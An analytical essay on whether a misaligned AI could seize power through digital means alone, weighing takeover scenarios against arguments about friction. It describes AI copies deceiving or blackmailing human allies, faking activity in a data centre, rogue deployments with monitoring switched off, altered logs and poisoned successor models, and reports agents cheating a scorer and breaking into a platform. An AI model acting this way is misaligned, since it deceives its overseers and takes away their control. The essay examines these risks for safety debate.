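# Whether an AI could gain power through digital means alone and avoid the accidents of the physical world

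## The question, and how chance failures add up in a plan

A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. AI safety researchers have long argued about whether such a system, if capable enough, could take power away from people, and how. Part of that argument concerns accidents. Coups, conspiracies and military campaigns often go wrong because trucks break down, messages arrive late or somebody misreads a map. Some people find this reassuring because they expect a hostile AI's plans to run into the same bad luck. The pessimist reply, which several writers have developed into full scenarios, is that the AI could avoid carrying out physical operations itself. It could break into computer systems, earn or steal money, and persuade or hire people, all over a network connection, where an attempt takes few resources and a failure leaves it free to try again. A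 digital route is a way of gaining influence that the AI itself carries out only through computers and networks. The question is whether a plan made of digital routes avoids the accidents that spoil other plans or only replaces them with different ones.

### Friction and the fog of war

Soldiers call such accidents friction. In *On War*, the Prussian officer Clausewitz used the word for whatever separates real war from war on paper. "Everything is very simple in War," he wrote, "but the simplest thing is difficult." His example is a traveller who expects to finish the last two stages of a day's journey by evening, four or five leagues with post-horses on a high road. At the next-to-last station he finds no horses, or bad ones. The country turns hilly, the roads are poor, night falls, and he is glad to reach any lodging at all. Each problem is small, but they add up. They add up faster in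 an army, because it consists of individuals and the least important of them can cause a delay. The military historian van Creveld also argues that friction tends to worsen as more people take part. One of his cases is Marshal Grouchy, whose communications with Napoleon failed in June 1815 and whose corps spent the day of Waterloo marching to and fro.

A related idea is the fog of war, which means that commanders act on information that is partial, late or wrong. Clausewitz never used the phrase, as The Bulwark's *The ‘Fog of War’ Is No Excuse* points out, but in his chapter on the theory of war he described commanders planning in a "mere twilight" which, like fog or moonshine, makes things look bigger and stranger than they are.

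Much of this friction comes from things like rain, mud and tired horses. The part that comes from matter, machines, weather, distance and bodies can be called physical contingency. An AI that acts only through a network avoids a good deal of it, but people disagree about how much friction is left.

*Clausewitzian Friction and Future War* (Barry Watts, 2004) tested the hope, common among American defence planners in the 1990s, that sensors and networks would remove the fog of war. Watts had flown combat missions over Vietnam and later worked on the US Air Force's survey of the 1991 Gulf War, in which one side had satellites, stealth aircraft and laser-guided bombs. Physical accidents still disrupted that side's plans. On the second and third nights, low cloud over Baghdad helped to abort or spoil more than half of the planned strikes by F-117 stealth aircraft. The failure to destroy Iraq's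 nuclear programme came instead from a lack of information. By the last days of the war the planners had identified fewer than half of the sites, so accurate bombs were of little help. They also misunderstood how the programme worked, because Iraq had redesigned and hidden it after an Israeli air raid in 1981.

Watts traced friction to three sources. People have physical and mental limits, which stress makes worse. Information is spread across places, times and people, so some key piece is always out of reach. Combat is also nonlinear, meaning that feedback can amplify differences too small for anyone to notice until they decide the outcome. He concluded that technology mostly moves friction around, and that the difference in friction between the two sides decides a fight, regardless of the absolute level.

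An AI does not get tired or frightened, so it might be well ahead of its opponents on human limits, and on Watts's account the advantage lies in being ahead. But a digital attacker would still face scattered information and feedback, which do not depend on physical conditions. Watts illustrates this with an experiment at the RAND Corporation, where James Dewar, James Gillogly and Mario Juncosa built a very simple computer model of a battle. Two sides wear each other down by fixed equations and call in reinforcements when their losses or the ratio of forces cross a threshold. The model has no weather and no randomness. The researchers fixed Blue's starting strength at 500 troops and varied Red's from 700 to 1,800. Adding troops sometimes turned a Red win into a loss. Red won with as few as 884 troops and lost with as many as 1,623, with many reversals in between. When the researchers scripted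 the reinforcements in advance, so that neither side was reacting to the state of the battle, the erratic results generally went away. They warned against drawing conclusions about real battles from so simple a model. Still, within the model, the two sides' reactions to each other made the conflict unpredictable without any physical accidents.

The wars of 2026 include a grimmer example of friction without a mechanical fault. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, describes a strike on the first day of the American air campaign against Iran that killed 150 people at an elementary school, 120 of them children. The strike was blamed on an AI targeting system that used data from before the school opened a decade earlier, and the humans who approved it did not check recent satellite images. Csernatoni (2026), in *The Fog of AI War*, grants that AI has brought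 real military gains, for example in coordinating missile defence, but also sees a new kind of fog, in which scores and target lists arrive faster than anyone can evaluate them.

### Rehearsal, and why software looks different

One remedy for friction is practice, and roboticists know a good deal about what happens when the practice is artificial. They train robots in simulators because a simulator can run thousands of robots at once, faster than real time, and start each run from exactly the same state. Then the robot goes out into the world and often does worse. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, call the difference between the simulated and the real environment the reality gap. They keep it apart from the performance gap, which is the difference in how well one control policy π does in the two places:

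performance gap = |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|

where J is the policy's expected total reward. The causes are mostly mundane. Batteries sag under load, gears have play in them, surfaces slip and parts wear out. Turbulent air is chaotic, so even a perfect model would not reproduce a particular gust. A policy can also score well in simulation by exploiting the simulator's mistakes, which is worse than useless outside it. Human beings are among the hardest things to model, and simulators usually reduce them to simple figures with preset movements. Nor can anyone reset the real world by putting every object back where it was, at the speed it was going.

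Policies trained in simulation can still work in the real world, and some have beaten human champions at drone racing. Aljalbout and colleagues note that a perfect copy of reality is neither achievable nor necessary, since a policy that tolerates the differences can still succeed.

Software looks like an exception to this problem, because a copy of a program is the program itself, while a simulated gripper is only a model of a real one. Someone who wants to break into a particular version of a mail server can install that version on a private machine, crash it ten thousand times, restore it after each crash, and approach the real target with a method that already works. Nobody at the target sees the earlier failures. This is the pessimist's strongest argument, and it seems right for this kind of task.

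The attacker cannot so easily copy the program's surroundings, which include how the administrators configured it, what else runs beside it, who reads the logs, and what those people do when something looks odd. Other digital routes offer even less to copy. An attacker cannot install a copy of a bank's fraud department or an electorate to rehearse on. Digital tasks therefore range from those that can be rehearsed almost exactly to those where simulating people is as hard as it is for roboticists.

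### Gaining power, keeping it, and doing without people

People who discuss AI and power often conflate three claims. The first is that an AI could gain influence, meaning money, access or people's attention. The second is that it could keep that influence after somebody with authority and resources has tried to take it away. The third is that it could survive without people, meaning that the machines would keep running when no human supplies electricity, spare parts or new chips. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra calls this self-sufficient AI.

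Suppose an AI steals ten million dollars. If the bank freezes the account the next morning, the AI loses what it gained. Even if the bank never notices, the AI can use the money only to buy what people are willing to sell, including the electricity for its own computers.

Organisations with much more than digital means have failed to keep what they gained. American forces had removed Iraq's government by May 2003. Writing more than a year later, Watts thought it "far from clear" whether the United States would get the stable country it wanted, and he counted this mismatch between means and ends as friction too. Clausewitz would have expected this difficulty, because he held that rules for conducting a battle are easier to write than rules for using its result. He thought the difficulties grow as one moves from material effects to effects on people's wills. For an AI, the corresponding step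 is conversion, which means turning a digital gain, such as money or access, into lasting control over people, places or machines. A demonstration that an AI can hack or earn money is much weaker evidence about conversion than about gaining.

### The arithmetic of retries

The role of retries is easier to see with some arithmetic. The numbers below are made up for illustration.

Take a plan with n steps that must all succeed. Each attempt at a step succeeds with probability p. A failed attempt reveals the plan and ends it with probability d, the exposure chance; otherwise the AI tries the step again. Write P for the chance of eventually getting through one step. Either the first attempt works, or it fails unnoticed and the AI is back where it started:

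P = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)P

Solving for P gives p / (p + (1 − p)d), and the chance of finishing all n steps is

[p / (p + (1 − p)d)]^n

For a plan of 20 steps:

| Exposure chance d | Chance of finishing, p = 0.9 | Chance of finishing, p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (every failure is fatal) | 12% | 0.0001% |
| 0.5 | 34% | 0.03% |
| 0.05 | 90% | 38% |

The top row reflects the comforting intuition that even an agent that succeeds nine times out of ten will probably not get through 20 steps if any mistake ends the plan. The bottom row reflects the pessimist's view. With p still at 0.9 but failed steps open to retry, the agent would fail about twice on average, and if each failure has only a one-in-twenty chance of exposing the plan, those failures will probably not stop it. Competence is less decisive than one might guess. An agent that fails half the time at d = 0.05 finishes about three times as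 often as one that fails a tenth of the time at d = 1. Much of the disagreement about digital routes is about d, though it may sound like a disagreement about how clever an AI could be.

A real plan would mix steps with different exposure chances. Suppose 15 of the 20 steps have d = 0.05 and the other five, perhaps those that require someone to show up at a building, have d = 1. With p still at 0.9, the chance of finishing drops from 90% to 54%, and those five steps account for nearly all the risk of failure. Keeping power has no last step, so the risk keeps adding up. At d = 0.05, the chance of success falls from 90% for 20 steps to 57% for 100 and 33% for 200. The decline would slow if the AI became strong enough that exposure no longer threatened it, which is one reason to ask how early in a plan that could happen.

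All these figures assume that failures are independent, and changing that assumption can matter as much as changing d, moving the answer from one end of the table's p = 0.9 column to the other. Suppose each step has a 10% chance of being impossible by the chosen method, however often the AI tries it. Retries then don't help, and the chance of finishing is 12% even if nobody ever notices a failure. Suppose instead that one hidden fact settles all 20 steps together, such as whether the defenders' monitoring can see this AI at all, and that this fact has a 90% chance of favouring the AI. The plan then succeeds 90% of the time, even at d = 1.

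There are reasons to expect dependent failures both among copies of an AI and among the defenders trying to stop it. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, warn that commanders who rely on the same AI models lose the variety of judgement that would let some of them notice what the models miss. A thousand copies of one AI have even less variety, and the thousandth may fail at a step for the same reason as the first. Defenders who all buy the same monitoring system have a similar problem, since whatever gets past one of them may get past them all. Hughes (2020), in *Fog, Friction, and Thinking Machines*, describes a further problem, which is that the uncertainties of individual machine-learning systems compound once the systems are networked, so that the whole behaves in ways nobody could predict from the parts.

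The formula also has no term for time, though a plan that needs many retries takes longer, which gives people more time to discover it for reasons unrelated to the failures. It also ignores the money, computing power and stolen accounts that attempts use up. Most seriously, it holds p and d fixed while the opponents learn. A failure that does not reveal the plan can still lead an administrator to repair the flaw, which lowers p, or to start watching more closely, which raises d. Clausewitz called this the "living reaction" of the enemy and thought that it worked against any regular plan. The AI would also learn from its failures, and which side learns faster will depend on the target.

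## The case that an AI could win power from inside a computer

Pessimists expect the AI to learn faster than its opponents, and the oldest reason they give is that it would be much cleverer than anyone trying to stop it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom credited such an AI with "cognitive superpowers". *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, summarised them. In this summary, the AI could research how to build a better AI, break into software anywhere in the world, manipulate people, and make a lot of money for itself or its human allies. It could plan well enough never to attempt a takeover that people might detect and stop. It could also develop weapons that are quick and cheap to build and would overpower any army.

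An AI could do everything on this list over a network except build the weapons. The planning ability matters most for the argument about accidents, because an AI with that ability would put off any step with a high risk of exposure until it was nearly sure to succeed. If one grants that, friction hardly matters, but the assumption already contains most of the conclusion.

### Hundreds of millions of human-level workers

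Karnofsky thinks AI systems would be dangerous even without superhuman abilities. He imagines AI systems about as capable as people, each able to do anything a person can do working remotely from a computer, and asks what would happen if they coordinated to overthrow humanity. He discusses their possible motives in other essays.

His argument starts from the fact that training an AI takes far more computing than running it, so whoever has just trained one has the means to run a great many copies. Karnofsky takes his framework from a report by Ajeya Cotra on how much computing a human-level AI might need. He assumes that training takes about 10^30 arithmetic operations and that a running copy uses about 10^14 operations per second:

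10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds ≈ 300 million years

The computing power that trained the AI could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. That is over a hundred times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population.

The number of copies depends heavily on the assumptions. Karnofsky assumes that running each copy takes about a tenth of the computing power in the report's central estimate, and using the central estimate instead would leave 30 million copies. He notes that the report's central assumptions taken together would give more copies than his, presumably because they also imply a larger training run. But even 30 million skilled workers who never sleep would be an enormous organisation, and it could grow by earning money to rent more hardware and by finding ways to run more copies on the hardware it had. Karnofsky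 thinks the copies' "virtual economy" might come to match or outgrow the human one. He asks readers to imagine a comparable number of highly skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. He thinks we would worry about them even though they could not touch anything here.

People could switch the computers off, and Karnofsky grants that this would make things harder for the AIs. Most of their servers would be in a few places, which people could attack or shut down if they realised what was happening. The AIs would therefore need an "AI headquarters", his term for property they controlled where they could safely run servers and factories, do research and build military equipment.

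He suggests several ways the AIs could get a headquarters. They could recruit human allies by deceiving them, blackmailing them or sincerely promising to treat them well later. They would give these allies valuable inventions and instructions for making money, and the allies would rent servers and buy property. Since the headquarters would officially belong to people, the authorities might not realise that AIs were using it. The AIs might also find security holes in the servers of the company that runs them and set up lasting "fakery" there. Managers would see AIs working hard on profitable projects, while the AIs were actually using the data centre as their headquarters or sending money out to establish one elsewhere.

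The AIs would mostly behave themselves until they were ready. Karnofsky compares them to a population before a revolution, which avoids isolated and hopeless attacks on its government until it sees a real chance of winning. People would catch the occasional AI stealing or lying, but he doesn't expect the world to stop using AI because of this. Once the AIs had a headquarters, they could expand it until they had enough allies and destructive power to make governments hesitate to attack, as many small countries do today. They could also spread themselves over several sites, some hidden.

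Keeping human-level AI scarce might not stop an AI from gaining power. Karnofsky describes a world in which such AI exists but most computers are not yet running it as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks", a phrase he borrows from the researcher Carl Shulman. A single AI could break into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, then recruit a few people, earn money and rent more servers. To an outsider, this might look like some traders renting computers for quantitative finance.

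Karnofsky's argument depends mostly on the number of AIs, which would help more with some tasks than with others. Millions of copies could search software for flaws in parallel, or earn millions of salaries. But if a plan depends on judging people correctly, millions of copies would not amount to millions of independent attempts, because copies tend to make the same mistake. Karnofsky also assumes that the AIs coordinate with one another, and his case is strongest if these include the AIs people rely on for help. He acknowledges that his account of how they would secure a headquarters is speculative. He offers it as a set of examples, and his argument rests on the general idea that so many capable minds would find some way.

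### Theft, persuasion and paid help

Later writers say more about how an AI might turn a foothold on the internet into power over people. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) write mostly about rivalry between governments, but in a short passage they imagine somebody releasing a capable AI agent (a model that takes actions by itself over many steps) without safeguards. They point out that North Korea has taken billions through cyber intrusions and cryptocurrency theft, and suggest that an AI could do the same on a larger scale. It could also keep copies of itself in scattered data centres and watch camera feeds or private messages for material to blackmail its opponents.

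North Korea is a good example of a hostile state that supports itself by digital theft and gets away with it. But its hackers work for a government that already has territory, an army and nuclear weapons. The stolen money adds to power the government holds for other reasons, so the case is weak evidence about whether stolen money can be turned into power.

Hendrycks and his co-authors rely on robots rather than money and blackmail for the rest of the plan. In what they call a simple path to catastrophe, the AI hacks the humanoid robots that several technology companies are developing for warehouses, factories and homes. It uses them to spread biological weapons, then rebuilds infrastructure under its own control, taking as long as it needs. They present this as a simplified baseline and think other plans might depend less on robots. But in this version the digital part of the plan starts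 a physical operation, which would be open to the breakdowns and bad modelling that trouble roboticists now.

Hendrycks and colleagues also describe a slower loss of control in which nobody seizes power. Companies let AI write emails, then run projects, then manage supply chains too complex for any person to follow. Firms that hold back lose to competitors that don't. People forget how to do the work, and switching the systems off becomes as disruptive as switching off the power grid. The AI would then not need to turn digital access into physical control, because people would have given it control of the machinery for ordinary commercial reasons. This may not count as an AI winning power by digital means, since it could happen without the AI planning anything.

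*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the most explicit account of what an AI would lack. Until robots are as dexterous and as common as people, they write, a rogue AI would have to rely on humans to act in the physical world and on human industry for energy and hardware. They expect it to get this help through persuasion. In a government or company with a strong hierarchy, the AI would need to influence only the people at the top, who direct everyone else. It might offer a dictator technological or political advantages in return for actions that suit its plan. It could also blackmail people with material obtained by hacking, or pay them from cryptocurrency wallets. Through social media, it could try to shift public opinion and push politics towards more data centres, less regulation of AI and better robots, each of which would make it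 less dependent on people or harder to stop.

Bengio and colleagues compare a superhuman persuader to an intelligent adult who talks a child into something against the child's interests. They also think an AI might discover forms of manipulation that people have no defence against, much as AI systems found Go moves that the best players had not foreseen. Both comparisons assume a very large gap in ability. A child is easy to persuade partly because, unlike many adults, the child has no lawyer, colleagues or security staff to consult.

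They acknowledge the main difficulty, which is that some people are hard to persuade and a failed attempt may leak part of the plan. The exposure chance for persuasion is therefore not close to zero. They suggest that the AI could build trust before asking for anything, only nudge people who are already hesitating between two choices, or borrow the methods spies and criminals use to hide their influence. These methods would probably lower the exposure chance but take time, which the AI may not have. They also note that an AI that expects its developers to shut it down or replace it might act early, before it could be confident of success.

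Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, go further than any of these writers. They argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superintelligence, meaning AI better than the best human at every mental task, would most likely kill everyone. The sixth chapter addresses how an AI stuck inside a computer could threaten people, according to its companion page, *We'd Lose*. Soares took up the same question after publication in an interview with Yascha Mounk, *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*. He said the digital and physical are "not separate worlds", since computers run on physics too, and that an AI that can get money can email people and pay them to do things.

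Soares adds that chatbots already have followers. Some people believe they live in symbiosis with an AI, and they pass coded messages to one another on internet forums, often because the AI asked them to. He calls this "a little bit like a robot body", though he says the codes are bad and the messages not very sane. The example shows that some people will do what even a fairly weak chatbot asks, but it is much weaker evidence that they could do difficult work reliably.

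His more general argument is an analogy. An observer of early humans might have said that they could never refine uranium, because their hands were too soft to dig up the ore. Humans eventually did it because their intelligence let them build tools and then use those tools to build better ones. By the same reasoning, it's a mistake to judge an AI by what it can do at first.

Yascha Mounk, the interviewer, objected that nobody was supervising early humans and able to step in. Soares agrees that people could still shut AI development down, but thinks this gets harder as computer chips spread. He thinks it would be too late by the time an AI smarter than the smartest human at everything was thinking a thousand times faster than people, on computers where nobody knew it was running. The analogy is also weak on accidents, because humans took a very long time to get from bare hands to uranium and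 had many physical failures along the way. Soares mentions alchemists who poisoned themselves with mercury and rocket engineers who died in explosions as evidence that people tend to get a new technology wrong at first. An AI building unfamiliar physical things might also get them wrong at first, unless it could work out in advance what humans had to learn by trying.

### The outside route and the inside route

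Most of these scenarios follow an outside route, in which the AI escapes its developer's control, earns or steals money, hires or persuades people, and builds its own base. On an inside route, the AI stays where its developer put it and gradually gains control of the company that runs it. Karnofsky's "fakery" was an early sketch of the inside route. Cotra gave a much fuller account in August 2026. She now works on loss-of-control risks at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test.

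Platformer, a technology newsletter, quotes her as writing that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". That figure is easy to misread as a probability. Cotra was comparing the incident with the milder cheating by AI agents that was publicly known six months earlier, and judging how much of the distance to a takeover this jump had covered. Her account of the remaining distance, which she filled out in a long interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra*, goes roughly as follows:

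1. Some agents get the access of an ordinary employee and start further agents that no human knows about, with monitoring switched off. This is a rogue deployment. Cotra imagines 100, 1,000 or perhaps 10,000 such agents.
2. The hidden agents compromise the systems that might reveal them. They could alter logs, read staff messages to learn whether anybody has noticed, or mislead the AI models that people use to investigate incidents.
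3. The company goes on buying computing power and training better models. The hidden agents recruit each new model, or tamper with its training data to make it loyal to them, and the new models help to conceal and enlarge the operation.
4. The company hands over more and more of its research and daily work to AI, until the hidden group controls the company in practice, along with the development of future systems.
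5. Governments and armed forces have meanwhile come to depend on those systems, so that the group can seize hard power.

Cotra gave a date only for the first stage of this sequence. Her post had first mentioned extremely rapid advances over the next six months close to the remark about being halfway to a takeover, and some readers took her to mean that a takeover might come in that time. On 30 August she explained that she thought the most advanced agents would likely be *capable* of establishing a rogue deployment within six months, or by about the end of February 2027. She said only that it seemed plausible for the later stages to follow. In the interview she said that a dramatic improvement in security at the AI companies could prevent even the first stage, but that she could not see enough of their defences to judge fully.

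Cotra worries more about an AI that operates inside an AI company than about one that escapes. An escaped AI has to find computers in what she calls "the hardscrabble world of the outside", while an AI inside the company might need only a few stolen credentials to get a huge pool of computing power and early contact with each new model. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed her, expects OpenAI and Anthropic to own most of the world's computing power from 2028, which would make either company a more valuable target. Cotra does not rule out a combination of the two routes, in which agents inside a company might set up copies of themselves elsewhere or instruct openly available models to help them.

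The inside route also makes physical work simpler than hiring strangers does, because the company's own staff and suppliers would go on installing chips, repairing cooling systems and paying for electricity for commercial reasons, without knowing they were helping the AI. AI agents also make many honest mistakes, and Cotra told the Dwarkesh Podcast that an investigator who found a strange error might therefore put it down to ordinary sloppiness. If she is right, any one failure could be quite unlikely to expose the AI.

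However, the agents would have to stay hidden for a long time on computers that somebody else owns and can switch off. Cotra concedes that slower AI progress would give people more chances to notice them, though she doubts that this would guarantee it. She also says that the agents in the July incident barely thought about deceiving people, because they were trying to fool an automated scorer. She thinks they could easily have put the same effort into deceiving human overseers if they had believed that humans were checking. That seems plausible, but the first two stages of her sequence depend on it, and nobody has yet caught agents carrying out such a plan to the end.

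### Four premises

The case for digital routes draws on four premises, and few of its defenders state all four. The least discussed is that software behaves predictably, so an attack that works in rehearsal will also work on the target. Hendrycks and colleagues come closest to stating it, in a passage about human attackers with AI tools. They note that operators of power and water systems often leave flaws unrepaired for years, so attackers have a target that doesn't change. Karnofsky relies only on the weaker claim that software is full of security holes and that finding them takes no exceptional skill.

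Writers disagree more about whether attempts are low-risk, meaning that a failure sets the AI back little and seldom exposes its plan. Hendrycks and his co-authors accept this for hacking, where a program can search tirelessly and needs to find only one flaw that the defenders missed. For Cotra's hidden agents, attempts would be low-risk for as long as people mistook their failures for honest errors. Bengio and colleagues recognize that failed persuasion can set an AI back badly. The patient AIs that Bostrom and Karnofsky describe wait, so they depend less on low-risk attempts and more on knowing when they are ready.

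The idea that money and persuasion scale has the widest support. On this view, an AI that can earn one salary, empty one cryptocurrency wallet or win over one official can do so thousands of times. Karnofsky applies this mainly to earning money and recruiting allies, Hendrycks and his co-authors apply it to theft, and Bengio and his co-authors apply it to influencing both leaders and the public. Soares's argument also depends on it, at least for money. Cotra's inside route could succeed without it, since the company already has money and people already want its products.

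The remaining premise is that people will act for the AI in the physical world. Cold Takes describes human allies renting the servers, Bengio and his co-authors describe leaders giving the orders, Soares describes people working for pay, and Cotra describes employees who think they are just doing their jobs. Hendrycks and his co-authors are the exception, since robots do the physical work in their main scenario.

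Nearly all of these writers accept that the AI would need physical control in the end. The headquarters Karnofsky describes has factories and weapons. Cotra expects AI to run drone armies and robots that do manufacturing and construction, and in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* she defines self-sufficient AI by its control of factories, mines, chip plants and the robots that operate them. These writers claim that an AI could gain a great deal before it had physical control, and could then use those gains to get it.

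The accounts differ on when an AI could survive being discovered. For Karnofsky, it would be when governments no longer dared to attack the AI's headquarters. On the slow path that Hendrycks and his co-authors describe, it would be when people depended on the AI too much to switch it off. In Cotra's sequence, it would be when armies relied on systems that hidden AI agents controlled. Until then, the computers' owners could still cut the power if they found out what the AI was doing.

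## The case that digital means do not escape friction

People who doubt these scenarios usually expect the owners to find out in time, or expect the plan to fail before there is much to find. One reason is that digital work has its own friction, because the hard parts involve other people. The other is that an AI might do everything right online and still control nothing that would protect it.

### Other people as friction

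The philosopher Toby Ord has observed that hackers and scammers already steal huge sums and blackmail people without being physically present. Stories of AI takeover often build on this. In *AI Can't Beat Stupid*, a 2023 essay in The New Atlantis, Adam Elkus complains that only the humans in these stories ever meet friction. In the stories, the AI has no body and depends on people for every physical act, yet enough of them do what it wants, when it wants.

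Elkus's counterexample is Vladimir Putin's plan for the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Putin planned largely alone and in secret, and relied on the secret services and their local networks to tell him how Ukrainians would respond, set up collaborators and stir up unrest. According to Elkus, falsehoods passed from informants to spies to senior officers to Putin, who heard what he wanted to hear because nobody was in a position to contradict him. Bad military planning and bad luck also contributed, but Elkus puts most weight on Putin's isolation, because a planner who knows the world only through other people's reports may learn too late that they are false. An AI that knows the world only through a network connection looks like an extreme case of such a planner.

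Putin had few ways to check what his officers told him, whereas an AI that had broken into the informants' phones could read what they were telling their friends. It still couldn't read what nobody had written down, and many Ukrainians may not have known whether they would fight until the tanks came. The AI might also have Putin's problem with its own subordinates. If it works through thousands of copies or lesser AI agents, it has to rely on their reports, and some may report successes they haven't had.

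Elkus also points out that people adapt to the systems that manage them. Uber and Lyft drivers have worked together to manipulate the companies' software into raising fares. Much internet traffic comes from fake users clicking on fake content, so a good deal of the data an AI used to study people would be fake, some of it produced by other AIs. Its targets would have AI tools too. Hackers also face adaptive opponents, and the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer argues that they must trade speed, strength of effect and control against one another, a constraint he calls the subversive trilemma.

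Elkus's last example, about crowds, is that American public health bodies failed to get the public to wear masks during the Covid-19 pandemic, despite their enormous combined brainpower and computing power. He considers that task trivial next to conquering humanity. He overstates the failure, since a great many Americans did wear masks. The difficulty also depends on how many people a plan needs. A mask campaign is in trouble if a third of the public ignores it, but a recruiter who needs forty helpers can write to a hundred thousand people and work with the few who answer. Unpredictable crowds are therefore a serious obstacle for an AI that has to win an election or keep order after taking power, but less of an obstacle for one that can choose whom it deals with.

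An AI that looks for people willing to help it risks exposure, because everyone who refuses has seen part of the attempt. The journalist Timothy B. Lee published two sceptical essays on AI takeover in 2023. The discussion of the later one in his newsletter, Understanding AI, includes the point that if a stranger starts asking several employees of one company oddly specific questions, the company will probably notice and tell its staff to stop talking. A critic replied that large organisations keep falling for phishing, fake messages that trick people into giving up passwords. That is true, but phishing needs only one careless click, while most takeover plans need people to keep helping for months.

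Another argument in the same discussion is that persuasion depends on trust and works best face to face, so an AI with no friends and no face would start at a huge disadvantage. This argument has held up less well, because chatbots now have devoted followers, as Soares noted, and an AI that people already use for advice is not a stranger to them.

### What a trillion dollars would not buy

Lee's objection about conversion would stand even if persuasion were easy. In his reply to the essay on Cold Takes, he couldn't accept the step where the AIs develop enough military technology to overpower civilisation. He granted the AI a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million remote workers, and asked what it would do next.

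An AI can't simply hire people and build factories for killer robots. Almost everywhere in the developed world, a large factory needs a permit, and local officials will want to meet the chief executive and know what the factory is for. The skilled workers will figure out what they are making, and some will report it. On a deserted Pacific island, the AI would first have to build ports and airports, which might take years, and the US government would notice the deliveries. Many small secret workshops could make small arms, but Lee thinks a global war also requires heavy equipment that workshops can't make. He admits that a superintelligent AI might think of something he can't.

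A secret project becomes much harder to hide as its workforce grows, because any worker might talk. Suppose, for illustration, that each worker has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting the project in a given year, independently of the others. A project with 100 workers then has a 90% chance of staying secret for the year. With 1,000 workers the chance is 37%, and with 10,000 it is about 1 in 22,000. An AI could keep a small conspiracy secret for quite a while, but it would be very unlikely to hide an arms industry unless the workers didn't know there was anything to report.

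Other sceptics stress how long it takes to develop new technology. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to get from initial design to production at scale, and the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford took about ten years to build and fit out. These projects needed special factories, materials, rounds of testing and know-how that people acquire only by doing the work. Adding more minds may not speed up scientific research much. The number of academic papers published each year has grown more than a hundredfold in about seventy years, but progress has not obviously sped up to match. An AI can master Go by playing against itself, but it can't learn how an unfamiliar material behaves by reasoning alone.

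Pessimists reply that intelligence can replace some of the testing. In a debate on Understanding AI, Lee said that a million fast AIs could design a rocket much sooner than people could, but somebody would still have to build and test it, because any workable simulation leaves things out and a supplier might send a part that doesn't match its specifications. His critic replied that engineers get skyscrapers right the first time, even when the design is new, because they have good models and a long record of past results. Both examples seem right, but a weapon meant to defeat every existing army probably wouldn't be as close to what engineers already understand as a new skyscraper is.

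Money also leaves the AI dependent on others. Governments can freeze its accounts. If it acts through a human front man, that person has to stay loyal, and if it gets territory, other countries can blockade it. Pessimists answer that advisers have often governed through a ruler. That is true, but some of them lost everything when the ruler stopped listening to them.

Some of Lee's readers on Understanding AI thought he was looking for the wrong kind of power. An AI that had taken over an Amazon warehouse could send goods anywhere, while the staff went on packing whatever appeared on their screens. An AI inside Google Maps could steer traffic. Neither would need loyal followers, because people already follow these systems' instructions. Both examples show how digital access can produce physical effects, but the effects would last only until somebody found the fault. Someone in the thread asked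 how anyone gets from traffic jams and toy drones to ruling the world.

*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5* makes a broader version of the readers' point. People already operate factories and surgical robots remotely, so an AI without a body could do the same if it had suitable equipment. Sceptics can accept this and still ask how the AI would get the equipment and keep it. The pessimists saw this gap more than a decade ago, when *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* asked its readers for ways an AI could get from an internet-connected computer to substantial physical resources, preferably without much advanced nanotechnology.

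### Whether people would attack a robot build-up

Even some people who expect AI to kill everyone have worked through the same difficulty. To outlive humanity, an AI needs machines to keep its electricity running. If it builds ordinary robots and factories, people can see them and attack before they are finished. If it strikes before it has them, it still runs in a few data centres that people can bomb, sabotage or unplug, and its power will fail anyway once nobody maintains the grid. Microscopic self-copying machines would solve the problem, since they could spread quickly and out of sight. This helps explain why nanotechnology features so heavily in the older scenarios. Someone who doubts that such machines are feasible should also think a sudden takeover less likely.

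One proposed way around this is for the AI to rule a single country through human figureheads and build its robots there, partly underground, in about a year. But the robot economy would have to grow to about the size of the world economy, which would be hard to hide.

A better reply is that the AI could act openly. If it can design a data centre that robots maintain, companies will buy one and help with whatever the robots can't do yet. An investment fund run by an AI could buy companies, hand more of their decisions to AI and make them more profitable, and few politicians would want to forbid that. Any large country that gave up AI would fear falling behind the others. When the robots' owners eventually began to push people off land and resources, it might resemble the enclosures in early modern England more than a war. Landlords fenced off common land, and the people who had used it could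 do little to resist.

This is the pessimists' best answer to the objection that people would notice the build-up. It also undermines the calculation that some worker would talk, because employees of an ordinary robot company have nothing to report. Its weakness is that the AI must do useful work for years, during which people can inspect it, retrain it or replace it with a rival's product. People would also be doing the conversion themselves, as in the slow loss of control that Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

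If an AI had already spread widely, governments might know about it and still have no good way to remove it. *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) describes a RAND Corporation analysis of what governments could do about an AI that had escaped control. One of the three options was to build a "hunter-killer" AI to destroy the escaped one.

### Slow and detectable, or impossible

Neither objection shows that takeover is impossible, and Elkus and Lee mostly don't claim that it is. Elkus says in The New Atlantis that his points do not decisively refute the scenarios. Lee told a reader that his first essay was about whether *fast* takeovers are plausible. He found it quite plausible that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned against them, so he wanted to keep it away from weapons and key infrastructure. If the two of them are right, a takeover would take time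 and leave traces.

A critic on Understanding AI found little comfort in this, arguing that if an intelligence analyst discovered a Russian plan to invade the United States, nobody would relax on hearing that Russia needed several years to build up its factories. That seems right, but the delay still helps, because people can use it to find the plan and improve their defences, provided that they notice something and agree on what it means.

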